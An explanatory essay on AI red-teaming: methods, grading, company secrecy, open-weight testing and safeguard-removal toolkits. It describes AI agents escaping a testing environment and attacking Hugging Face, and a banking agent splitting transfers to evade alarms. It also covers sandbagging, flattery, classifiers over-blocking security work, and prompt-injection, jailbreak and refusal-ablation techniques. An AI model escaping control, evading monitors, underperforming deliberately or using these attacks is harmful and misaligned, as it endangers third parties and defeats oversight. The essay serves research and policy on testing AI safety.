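# Why AI red-teaming expertise stays inside private companies, and how outside researchers could get access

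## What is AI red-teaming, and what do its practitioners know?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model or system to find its faults before someone else exploits them. A red team may try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon or to leak private data, or a tester may pose as a user in distress to see what advice the chatbot gives. A US executive order of October 2023 defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sets out four steps that most exercises on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) follow: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the system and test later systems.

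According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the name comes from military war games in which American planners set "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into an organisation's network with its permission. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022; less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that date. The term is still loosely defined, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024), a survey of industry cases and research papers, found significant open questions about what it covers.

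Red-teaming differs from benchmark testing, which puts one fixed set of prompts to every model and yields a score, making models easy to compare. Microsoft's red team points out in a review of its own work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), that a benchmark can measure only the harms its makers thought of beforehand. A red team looks for harms that nobody has listed yet, and changes its approach as the system responds. Some tests combine the two approaches. For example, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons applies publicly known attacks and measures how far a model's safety grade drops under them, though a good result doesn't show that the model would withstand a new attack.

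An audit, by contrast, examines whether the company has sound safety procedures and follows them. The auditor may read red-team reports as evidence without attacking anything. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* lists checks on a company's safety protocols separately from tests of what a system can do and how it behaves.

### Models, safeguards and access

How closely a tester can examine a model depends on how the developer has released it. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama models. The download includes the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. A *hosted model* stays on its owner's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Outsiders normally have only *black-box access* to a hosted model, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access*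 adds the weights, the model's internal states, and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, but companies give outsiders deeper access to hosted models only gradually, if at all.

*Safeguards* are measures to stop harmful use. Anthropic protects its Claude Fable 5 model by training it to refuse, running classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), controlling who gets access, and monitoring use afterward. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets its trained refusals, but the other safeguards stay with whoever operates the service. Downloading the weights also gives attackers full white-box access. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair a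 fault after release, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

A developer can release an open model without sharing the knowledge of how to test it. People who download the model get its parameters, but they may not get the prompts the developer's red team used to break an earlier version, the rules the team used to grade the replies, or any record of what users have tried since.

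### One exercise, from threat model to retest

*Evaluation knowledge* is everything a tester needs besides the model itself. It comes in three kinds, and a single exercise uses all of them. The first is material people can write down, such as prompt sets, grading rules and code. The second is records that build up while a system is in use, such as usage logs and incident files. The third is skill, especially in *elicitation* (getting a model to show the most it can do) and in judging how serious a finding is.

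A red team begins with a *threat model*, an account of who might attack, how and for what purpose. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their email. The assistant has difficulty telling its operator's instructions from text in the inbox, so it puts a malicious link into its summary. Microsoft's template for threat models covers the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact, and its red team recommends starting from the impact and working backwards. The actor may also be an ordinary user who comes across a fault by accident. Microsoft has published the template, so anyone can use it, but knowing what real scammers are trying this month requires records of their activity. Sinha and colleagues tell red teams to build profiles of attackers from threat intelligence and system telemetry,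 and to update them frequently. Telemetry is the automatic log of a system's activity, and it is collected by whoever runs the system.

Next the team *chooses its target*. It can attack the model alone or the whole assistant, including its mailbox connection and filters, and it can test a version from before or after the developer added safeguards. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, testing an early version without safeguards shows the model's raw abilities but not the risk of the finished product, while testing the released product shows that risk only after users already have it. At OpenAI, internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test because they have seen earlier test results and know which new abilities to expect, which is again knowledge from records. Choosing a target also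 takes skill. Bullwinkel and colleagues note, for example, that it is not worth attacking a small model with encoded instructions if it cannot read encoded text.

Testers then make *attack attempts*, using prompts they write by hand, generate in bulk with another model, or produce by combining the two methods. Much of this can be written down or coded, and Microsoft gives away its own toolkit, PyRIT. But a prompt set depends on its makers' judgement, which can be poor. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as breaches of OpenAI's rule on political activities, and found one clear breach, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. A list of old prompts also helps little when the model refuses all of them and the tester has to think of something else. One of the 22 practitioners interviewed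 for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) described the task as a search through all possible combinations of text, which are too many for anyone to try. Testers also need persistence. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, so a tester who gave up after an hour would have called the later versions secure.

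The next step is *grading*, or deciding which attempts succeeded, which can be done by a person, a program or another model. Grading is easy for the email assistant, because the grader only has to check whether the link appears in the summary. It is much harder for harmful text. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated graders to identical outputs. On the same 520 replies from one Llama model, one grader counted 1.9 per cent as successful attacks and another 7.7 per cent, while a researcher who read them all counted 5.0 per cent. The low figure was mostly due to missed misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. The high figure was largely due to refusals that the grader counted as successes, mostly replies to requests about bombs or weapons. Written rules narrow such gaps but do not close them. The researcher could judge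 whether a piece of code would work, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise trust model graders to spot hate speech, but call in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

A confirmed failure gets a *severity rating*. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. Assessors score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if they judge that the formula understates the danger. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have rated as severe in December 2021, assuming no other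 tool could find the flaw then, but the same model behaviour rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. So although the scale is public, using it takes judgement and up-to-date knowledge of what attackers can already do.

People outside the red team usually fix the faults it finds. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the remedies, such as further training or an input filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Knowledge of a fault can also fail to reach other companies. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting training data from models. Its discoverers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with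 the same weakness.

The last step is the *retest*, which puts some of the testers' skill into writing. When outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs and used a GPT-4 grader to check that the system refused or reworded the forbidden ones. Ahmad and colleagues value such prompt sets because the company can rerun them quickly and cheaply on later models. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. Even a clean retest has limited meaning, since red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but, as CSET stresses, cannot prove that none remains.

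### Two teams, one model

A published result leaves out much of how the test was run, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two teams test the same model on the same 200 harmful requests. Team A sends each request once, and its grader counts every reply that is not a refusal as a failure. It records 24 failures and publishes a failure rate of 12 per cent. Team B makes up to ten attempts at each request, rewording it after each refusal based on the model's reply. Its stricter grader counts only replies that contain specific help someone could use. Team B succeeds on 90 requests and publishes a failure rate of 45 per cent. If each team also ran the other's grader over its own transcripts, there would be four results for the same model.

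| | Any reply that is not a refusal counts | Only usable help counts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per request | 24 of 200 (12%), Team A | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Up to ten adapted attempts | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%), Team B |

The stricter grader lowers the rate, but the extra attempts raise it by much more. A reader who has only the two published figures cannot separate these effects and might well conclude that the model got worse between the tests.

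It is also unclear how much of the 45 per cent is due to Team B's skill, because the figure is consistent with two very different cases. In the first, every request has the same 5 per cent chance of getting through on any try. Ten tries without any rewording would then succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and Team B's adaptations would have added little. In the second, ten requests always get through and the other 190 never do unless someone rewords them. Repetition alone would then leave the rate at 5 per cent, and the other 40 percentage points would be due to Team B's skill.

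Real results differ in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study, where 31 per cent had succeeded against a Llama 2 model on a single try. They sent each request 50 times, unaltered, at a setting that makes replies more varied, and 83 per cent succeeded at least once. They used their own grader, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they expected the graders to mostly agree. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88 per cent.

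Even if the same grader scores two models, their reported failure rates may not be comparable. The expected reported rate is *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the true failure rate, *t* is the share of real failures the grader catches and *f* is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. If both models truly fail half the time, a grader with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 on the first model's replies would report a 60 per cent failure rate. With *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second's, it would report 46 per cent, although it is right 80 per cent of the time on each.

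Testing several models under identical conditions removes some of these problems. The research organisation FAR.AI did this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated that an attacker could break each of the two weakest models for under $300, but found no reliable way to break the two strongest for less than about $14,000. A developer can use such a ranking to see how its safeguards compare with others, but it still needs people who know how to look for new weaknesses.

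Published accounts of red-teaming often leave out even the parts of the method that could be written down. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. NPR found that system cards, the reports companies release with new models, can give little detail about how the developer reached its results. Practitioners are also hard to reach. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who note that red-teaming in industry is often confidential, invited 16 people from industry to an interview, and three agreed.

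## Why has this knowledge collected in a few companies?

AI companies acquired some of their evaluation knowledge without planning to, because building and running popular AI systems also gave them usage logs, computing power and skilled staff. They deliberately keep other knowledge inside by having outside testers sign secrecy agreements and by treating test methods as trade secrets. Companies also gain little from publishing their methods, which has much the same effect, although nobody planned it.

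### Usage logs and unreleased versions

The owner of a hosted model can log every prompt and reply, but outsiders cannot see those logs. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from the AI institute Stanford HAI, this makes chatbots harder to study than social media, where much of the content is public.

The logs help a company decide what to test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when OpenAI chooses areas for a red team, it can draw on past problems with its content policies and on how it expects people to use the system. An outsider has to guess at both. Companies gain this advantage by running the service. The developer of an open-weight model also lacks it, because people who run the model on their own computers leave no record with the developer.

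Companies also have early versions of their models that lack safeguards and are never released to the public. These are useful for elicitation because the released model's refusals can hide its capabilities. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that these versions are harder to use, often need separate technical support and may not show everything the finished model can do.

Companies produce early versions of a model as they develop it, but they choose to restrict access to them. Feffer and Sinha found that even expert testers mostly worked through a programming interface and only sometimes received a version without safeguards. Companies have good reason to be cautious, since a leaked model that never refuses would be useful to criminals. But a company could let assessors work with such a version on its own premises without giving them a copy.

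### Computing power and staff

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their share of total performance among the machines it covers rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the rest came from machines with mixed ownership or funding. The real shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do.

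These figures overstate the problem for red-teaming. They measure ownership, and universities and governments can rent time on many of the private machines. They also cover AI computing as a whole, but a person writing attacks by hand needs very little. Computing power matters more when one model generates attacks on another. Feffer and Sinha found that the main limits on this kind of testing were the number of prompts and the computing needed to retrain models, and that the testing usually required full access to the model's parameters. A university team with a small budget can therefore find a new kind of attack but may not be able to run it at the scale a company can.

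Companies have also hired most of the new researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that industry hired 76 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2010, while universities hired 72. By 2022 the numbers were 280 and 79, a lead the report attributes partly to industry's high salaries. In 2024, 62.75 per cent of new AI PhDs went to industry and 31.59 per cent to academia. Among those who went into industry, academia or government, industry's share that year was 65 per cent, down from a peak of 77 per cent in 2022.

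Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new PhDs going to universities rose from 79 to 145, while the number hired by industry rose by only eight, to 288. This recent trend does not fit the common story of a brain drain from universities. But the figures leave out experienced researchers who change jobs, and they are weak evidence about red-teamers, many of whom come from computer security or other fields. Red-teamers learn much of their skill through practice, and the largest exercises on the newest models take place at companies, so a new university researcher may have few chances to gain the same experience.

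### What outside testers hand over

Companies also learn from people they do not employ. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company starts with its open questions about a model and the threats it anticipates, then looks for a suitable mix of people. It may consider their profession, education, age, gender, location and languages. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of the model acting on its own or seeking power, while for DALL-E 3 it focused more on misleading images and bias. Testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms.

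OpenAI gives the testers instructions and an interface, and usually asks them to record their findings in a set format. A record can include the prompt and the reply, the type of problem, a risk rating and the tester's reasons for that rating. OpenAI then works out whether its policies cover the behaviour. If none does, it decides whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. It also turns some findings into automated tests, as it did with DALL-E 3. People testing the speech features of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and a test of whether the model keeps to its preset voice.

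This arrangement moves knowledge from the testers to the company. When testers explain their risk ratings, they put part of their judgement into writing. OpenAI can combine it with what everyone else found, while each tester has only their own part of the results.

Secrecy agreements can stop testers from sharing what they learn. When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in September 2023, it said that membership would not prevent them from publishing their own research, but that red-teaming projects often involved non-disclosure agreements or remained confidential indefinitely. A tester bound by such an agreement can reuse the skills they learned, but may not be able to publish the prompts or tell other testers what worked. Some bug bounties, which pay people to report faults, also have secrecy terms.

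Ahmad and colleagues describe two risks that might justify these agreements, though they do not discuss the agreements themselves. An attacker could use a jailbreak that is not yet widely known, and testers with early access to a model could gain an unfair advantage in research or business. Both risks usually shrink with time, as the company fixes the fault and releases the model. They are therefore a better reason to delay disclosure than to keep findings secret permanently, except when the same attack still works on other models.

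### Trade secrets and unpublished methods

US law protects information as a trade secret only if it has commercial value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that publishes its attack prompts or grading rules gives up that protection for them. Ahmad and colleagues say that concern about intellectual property can also make outside red-teaming impractical, in which case a company may use its internal team instead.

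According to Stanford HAI's policy brief, few companies help outsiders test their systems because companies fear exposing flaws in their products. This is plausible, but the claim about motives comes from researchers who campaign for better protection of outside testers.

Even a company with nothing to hide has little reason to publish. It pays for the testing, its competitors can use the results for free, and any fault it reveals may bring bad publicity. Academics have more to gain from publishing, but their papers also leave out much of the practical knowledge. Feffer and Sinha reviewed 104 research papers and found that they were mainly about the type of risk and the method of attack, with less on who did the testing and what resources they used.

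In the same 2024 survey, Feffer and Sinha examined what the organisers of six red-teaming exercises had made public. The six were company tests of Bing Chat (Microsoft), GPT-4 (OpenAI), Gopher (DeepMind), and Claude 1 and Claude 2 (Anthropic), plus the public event at DEF CON. They found these cases through public reports and news stories, so the sample leaves out any exercise that a company never mentioned.

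The organisers of only three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises, while OpenAI and DeepMind released only examples. Anthropic withheld details of its national security tests because it considered them too sensitive, and was still developing a way to share them with the right people. None of the organisers reported the full cost. They usually reported what they paid crowd workers, who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but not what they spent on experts. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release.

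Without cost figures, an outside group cannot easily judge whether it could afford a similar exercise. Feffer and Sinha also found that companies often left out details of their fixes, so readers could not tell whether a fault remained. All six exercises uncovered harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

Companies have since published more about the size of their exercises. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, reported more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. These numbers show how much effort went into the testing, but another team could not use them to repeat it. Stanford HAI had similarly complained in February 2025 that companies did not release reproducible evaluations, so outsiders could not check the results of internal red-teaming. NPR found that more recent system cards can have the same gap.

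### The incidents in California's complaint

A California lawsuit concerns another kind of record, that of incidents that occur while a company tests its own systems. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued the company on 16 November.

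The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and says the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

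OpenAI rejects the idea that it has been secretive. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office. The statement does not address the number of incidents.

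No court has ruled on the allegations. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Some of the 80 may have been minor, since they are cases that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

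Even minor cases would help people who design tests for AI agents, because they could show how earlier agents got out and which alarms failed to go off. If California's account is correct, outside researchers have been designing these tests without most of that evidence.

OpenAI did not always make good use of its records either. By its own account, it learned of the loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face reported the attack. According to NPR, it has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important. The wider industry may have a similar problem. Johnson (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026) reports that evaluation groups such as the nonprofit METR have told Congress that many leading companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or rely on written instructions to restrain them.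 A company can therefore hold the only record of an incident that none of its staff has noticed.

### The companies' case for keeping knowledge inside

Companies can defend some of this secrecy on practical grounds. An internal team can start testing a new version at once, while outsiders first need accounts, instructions and often a contract. By the time they report, the developer may have changed the model and made their findings out of date. These delays are a good reason for internal teams to test first, but they do not explain why a company would keep its methods private after release.

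User privacy is a stronger argument. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and removing names from a conversation does not always hide who wrote it, so companies have good reason not to publish raw logs. Privacy does not justify withholding grading rules or the cost of an exercise, however, and Feffer and Sinha consider cost figures fairly safe to release. A company could also publish a count of incidents, with a short description of each, without revealing anyone's conversations.

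Confidentiality can also protect the public, because a published jailbreak may help attackers before the company fixes it. This argument is weaker for the many methods that outsiders have already discovered. In 2023, a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University used an automated search to find strings of text that could break the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. That year, researchers at Brown University also got past GPT-4's refusals by translating requests into less widely used languages. A Princeton-led group showed that a small amount of further training could remove a model's safeguards, and Ahmad and colleagues cite this work as an example of what academic red-teamers can contribute.

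These researchers published early, but they may not have been the first to find the weaknesses. OpenAI's red-teamers, for example, discovered that GPT-4 could read and write encoded text, and the company built further tests around that finding. If a company keeps a discovery to itself, outsiders cannot know when it was made. Industry researchers have published important attacks too. A team led from Google DeepMind developed the training-data extraction method that OpenAI later patched.

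The academic work shows that outsiders can find whole classes of attack without a company's logs or unreleased models. Skill is probably the least concentrated kind of evaluation knowledge, and it may spread further if universities keep hiring more of the new PhDs. Records are the most concentrated, because even highly skilled outside testers cannot work out from a model's replies what its users have tried or how often it has failed inside the company.

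## What can outsiders test on an open-weight model, and what do they lack?

Outsiders have white-box access to an open-weight model, so they can examine and alter it freely. However, they do not get the developer's evaluation knowledge, and most do not own enough hardware for the largest models.

### What the weights make possible

Testers can use an open-weight model's gradients to search for jailbreaks by calculation as well as by trial and error. In 2023, a Carnegie Mellon team ran an automated search that required the weights of open models, but the strings it found also worked on hosted chatbots.

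A model's internal states can reveal differences that don't show in its replies. Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope, a set of tools that breaks the internal states of its Gemma 2 models into parts people can try to interpret. Even partial access helps. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that some standard measures of accuracy need probability scores, which hosted services such as GPT-4 did not supply.

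A tester can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Attackers can do the same, and ordinary users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it. Some companies also let users fine-tune hosted models, but the company can then inspect the training examples.

Testers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can send it as many prompts as they like. Nobody else sees the prompts, and there is no account to suspend. Hosted models can also interfere with legitimate security work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on Claude models had wrongly classified their analysis as an attack.

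Finally, a downloaded model does not change, so other testers can always repeat an experiment on the same model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month and which the company cannot recall.

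Outsiders may still get a different result if they use different settings. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says its scores on one public coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are differences in the standing instructions, the software around the model and the amount of text the model is allowed to produce.

A test of the weights also leaves out any filters and monitoring that a company adds when it builds a chatbot on the model.

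### What the download leaves out

OpenAI has chosen four assessors to examine its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says they may talk to its engineers and receive source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and versions of a model from different stages of training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets only one version and some documentation.

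Without the training data, a tester cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer in training. The data would also show whether the developer had filtered out dangerous material. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and another in which filtering failed on gpt-oss. They found the results hard to compare because developers often don't say how much they filtered.

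Developers also say little about their own tests. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Only gpt-oss came with a report on the results of deliberately tampering with the model. The other developers may have run such tests without mentioning them, but outsiders still have no results from those developers to build on.

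Outsiders lack *usage logs* for a different reason. Even the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have a complete set, and a company that hosts the model can log only its own customers' use. By contrast, Anthropic could find people whose use of its hosted model, Claude, might support biological weapons development.

Specialists are scarce too. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult chemists or virologists on weapons and psychologists or sociologists on psychological harm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) says that the people able to run expert red-teaming at scale work mainly at AI labs. The paper gives no count, but the claim fits the hiring figures for AI researchers.

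### How much hardware a test needs

A model runs at a practical speed only if its weights fit in the processors' memory. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which reduces computation but not the memory they need.

The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters take 1.05 TB of memory if each parameter takes one byte. A machine usually has eight processors. If each has 141 GB of memory, as Nvidia's H200 does, together they hold 1.128 TB, which leaves 78 GB for the text the model is processing. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 2.1 TB and need at least 15 of these processors, so the tester has to connect two machines.

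Ordinary full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the weight and two hold its gradient. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that determine how far each training step moves it. For a model with about 1.05 trillion parameters, the total is 16.8 TB, which takes 120 processors, or 15 machines.

Methods such as *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoid most of this. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A 10,000 by 10,000 grid of weights contains 100 million numbers. LoRA can adjust it with two narrow grids, for example 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, which together contain 320,000 numbers, or 0.32 per cent as many. If the same share held across the whole model, the add-on would need only about 54 GB of memory, even at 16 bytes per parameter.

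| Task on a 1.05-trillion-parameter model | Memory | Minimum number of 141 GB processors |
|---|---|---|
| Running it at one byte per parameter | 1.05 TB | 8 |
| Running it at two bytes per parameter | 2.10 TB | 15 |
| LoRA with one-byte original weights | 1.10 TB | 8 |
| LoRA with two-byte original weights | 2.15 TB | 16 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16.80 TB | 120 |

These are minimums, because training also needs memory for the examples and intermediate results. LoRA on eight processors would leave only 24 GB for both, so a tester would probably need more than eight.

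Testers can rent processors by the hour, and 120 cost 15 times as much as eight at the same hourly rate. Casper and colleagues say that a single attack that removes safeguards by fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models that resist thousands of training steps. Thorough testing costs much more because the result depends on the examples, the length of training and the size of each step. Trying five step sizes, four sets of examples and three lengths of training takes 60 runs. Casper and colleagues consider testing every possible combination impractical.

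A tester who only wants to send prompts can pay a hosting company instead. In May 2026 CAISI listed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at $1.74 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $3.48 per million output tokens. At those prices, sending 160 short requests 50 times each, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with Llama 2, would cost about $30 if each reply were 1,000 tokens long. But the tester would have only black-box access, and the host could read the prompts.

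### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Developers usually test an open-weight model with its safeguards in place, although anyone who downloads it can remove them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, released free software to measure the *safety gap*, which they define as the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

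The toolkit removes safeguards by fine-tuning or *refusal ablation*. With fine-tuning, a tester can imitate an attacker by training the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or a careless user by training it on 50 or 1,000 harmless examples. Refusal ablation needs no training. The software compares the model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the pattern that goes with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it.

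The next step measures compliance and knowledge separately. For compliance, the model receives 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated grader labels each response as an answer or a refusal. For knowledge, the model takes a public multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 harmless questions in related fields. The software reads the model's choice from the probabilities it gives each option, so even a model that would refuse gets a score. Multiplying the compliance rate by the share of correct answers gives an estimate of "effective dangerous capabilities".

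Dombrowski and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The smallest Llama model answered about 55 per cent of the biology questions correctly, and the largest answered about 85 per cent correctly. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95 per cent but barely changed the models' knowledge.

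Suppose the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 5 per cent of requests before their safeguards were removed and 95 per cent after. The smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two would look almost equally safe as released, although the larger one would be much more dangerous without its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore consider tests with the safeguards in place misleading for open-weight models.

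The score is only a rough guide to danger. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too high if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the knowledge test. A model that never refused and guessed at random among the four options would still score 0.25. Fine-tuning also typically lowered models' accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, which the main score does not reflect. Refusal ablation caused little such damage.

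Another AI model wrote the 1,111 questions, and a classifier screened them. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred a test with realistic questions and expert answers, but they knew of none and thought publishing one could be a security risk. The toolkit can therefore test whether a model is willing to help, but a specialist would still have to judge whether the help would work.

Hardware limited the study too. On a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, the toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was too large, so the team wrote separate software to fine-tune a compressed version and could not try refusal ablation on it. They also tested only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

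### The gaps that the Columbia Convening found

In November 2024, the nonprofit Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 AI experts and practitioners to San Francisco to discuss safety and open AI. Participants in this *Columbia Convening* listed the free tools and data available for each type of harm and noted what was missing. François and colleagues published the results, with updates through April 2025.

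The participants listed many tests for harmful text, but the tests used different categories, so combining them required relabeling the data, which can be expensive. Most tests used single prompts with no follow-up, whereas real users can keep rewording a request. Filters mainly covered English text in chatbots. The participants found too few safety tests for models that handle images or sound, and no non-English data sets for jailbreaks.

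They found no benchmark for leaks of personal information, and some of the data for privacy testing was licensed only for academic use. Child-safety testing had few data sets and no open benchmark, partly because the law restricts who may hold the material.

AI agents posed a harder problem because a test that grades one action at a time can miss harm that comes from several actions together. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that can check balances, save payment details and schedule transfers. Each action is harmless alone, but together they could let the agent split a large transfer into several small ones that set off no alarm.

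More tools would not necessarily mean better testing. François and colleagues cite research on the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It found that many of the tools used faulty or discredited measures. One limit of the convening is that its organisers favour openness. Another is that it focused on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, so its list of gaps is less informative about expert attackers.

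### Public tools, a prize challenge and public exercises

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Mozilla and Columbia launched ROOST, which builds and maintains free safety software. The Safety Gap Toolkit added tests for tampering, which Casper and colleagues say few other tools offer. They also say no toolkit yet covers the full range of tampering methods.

*DeepSight* (2026), another toolkit, covers both harmful content and more advanced risks such as deception. It compared 14 models on the advanced risks, and their overall scores spanned about 13 percentage points. No model did best on every test. DeepSeek-R1 came first on a test of whether models deliberately underperform, but last on two others. Someone who ran only one of these tests could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which model was safest.

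In August 2025 OpenAI offered outsiders $500,000 in prizes on the competition website Kaggle for finding new faults in its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It wanted examples of behaviour such as cheating on a task, hiding intentions, misusing tools or performing worse when tested. OpenAI said each new fault could become a reusable test.

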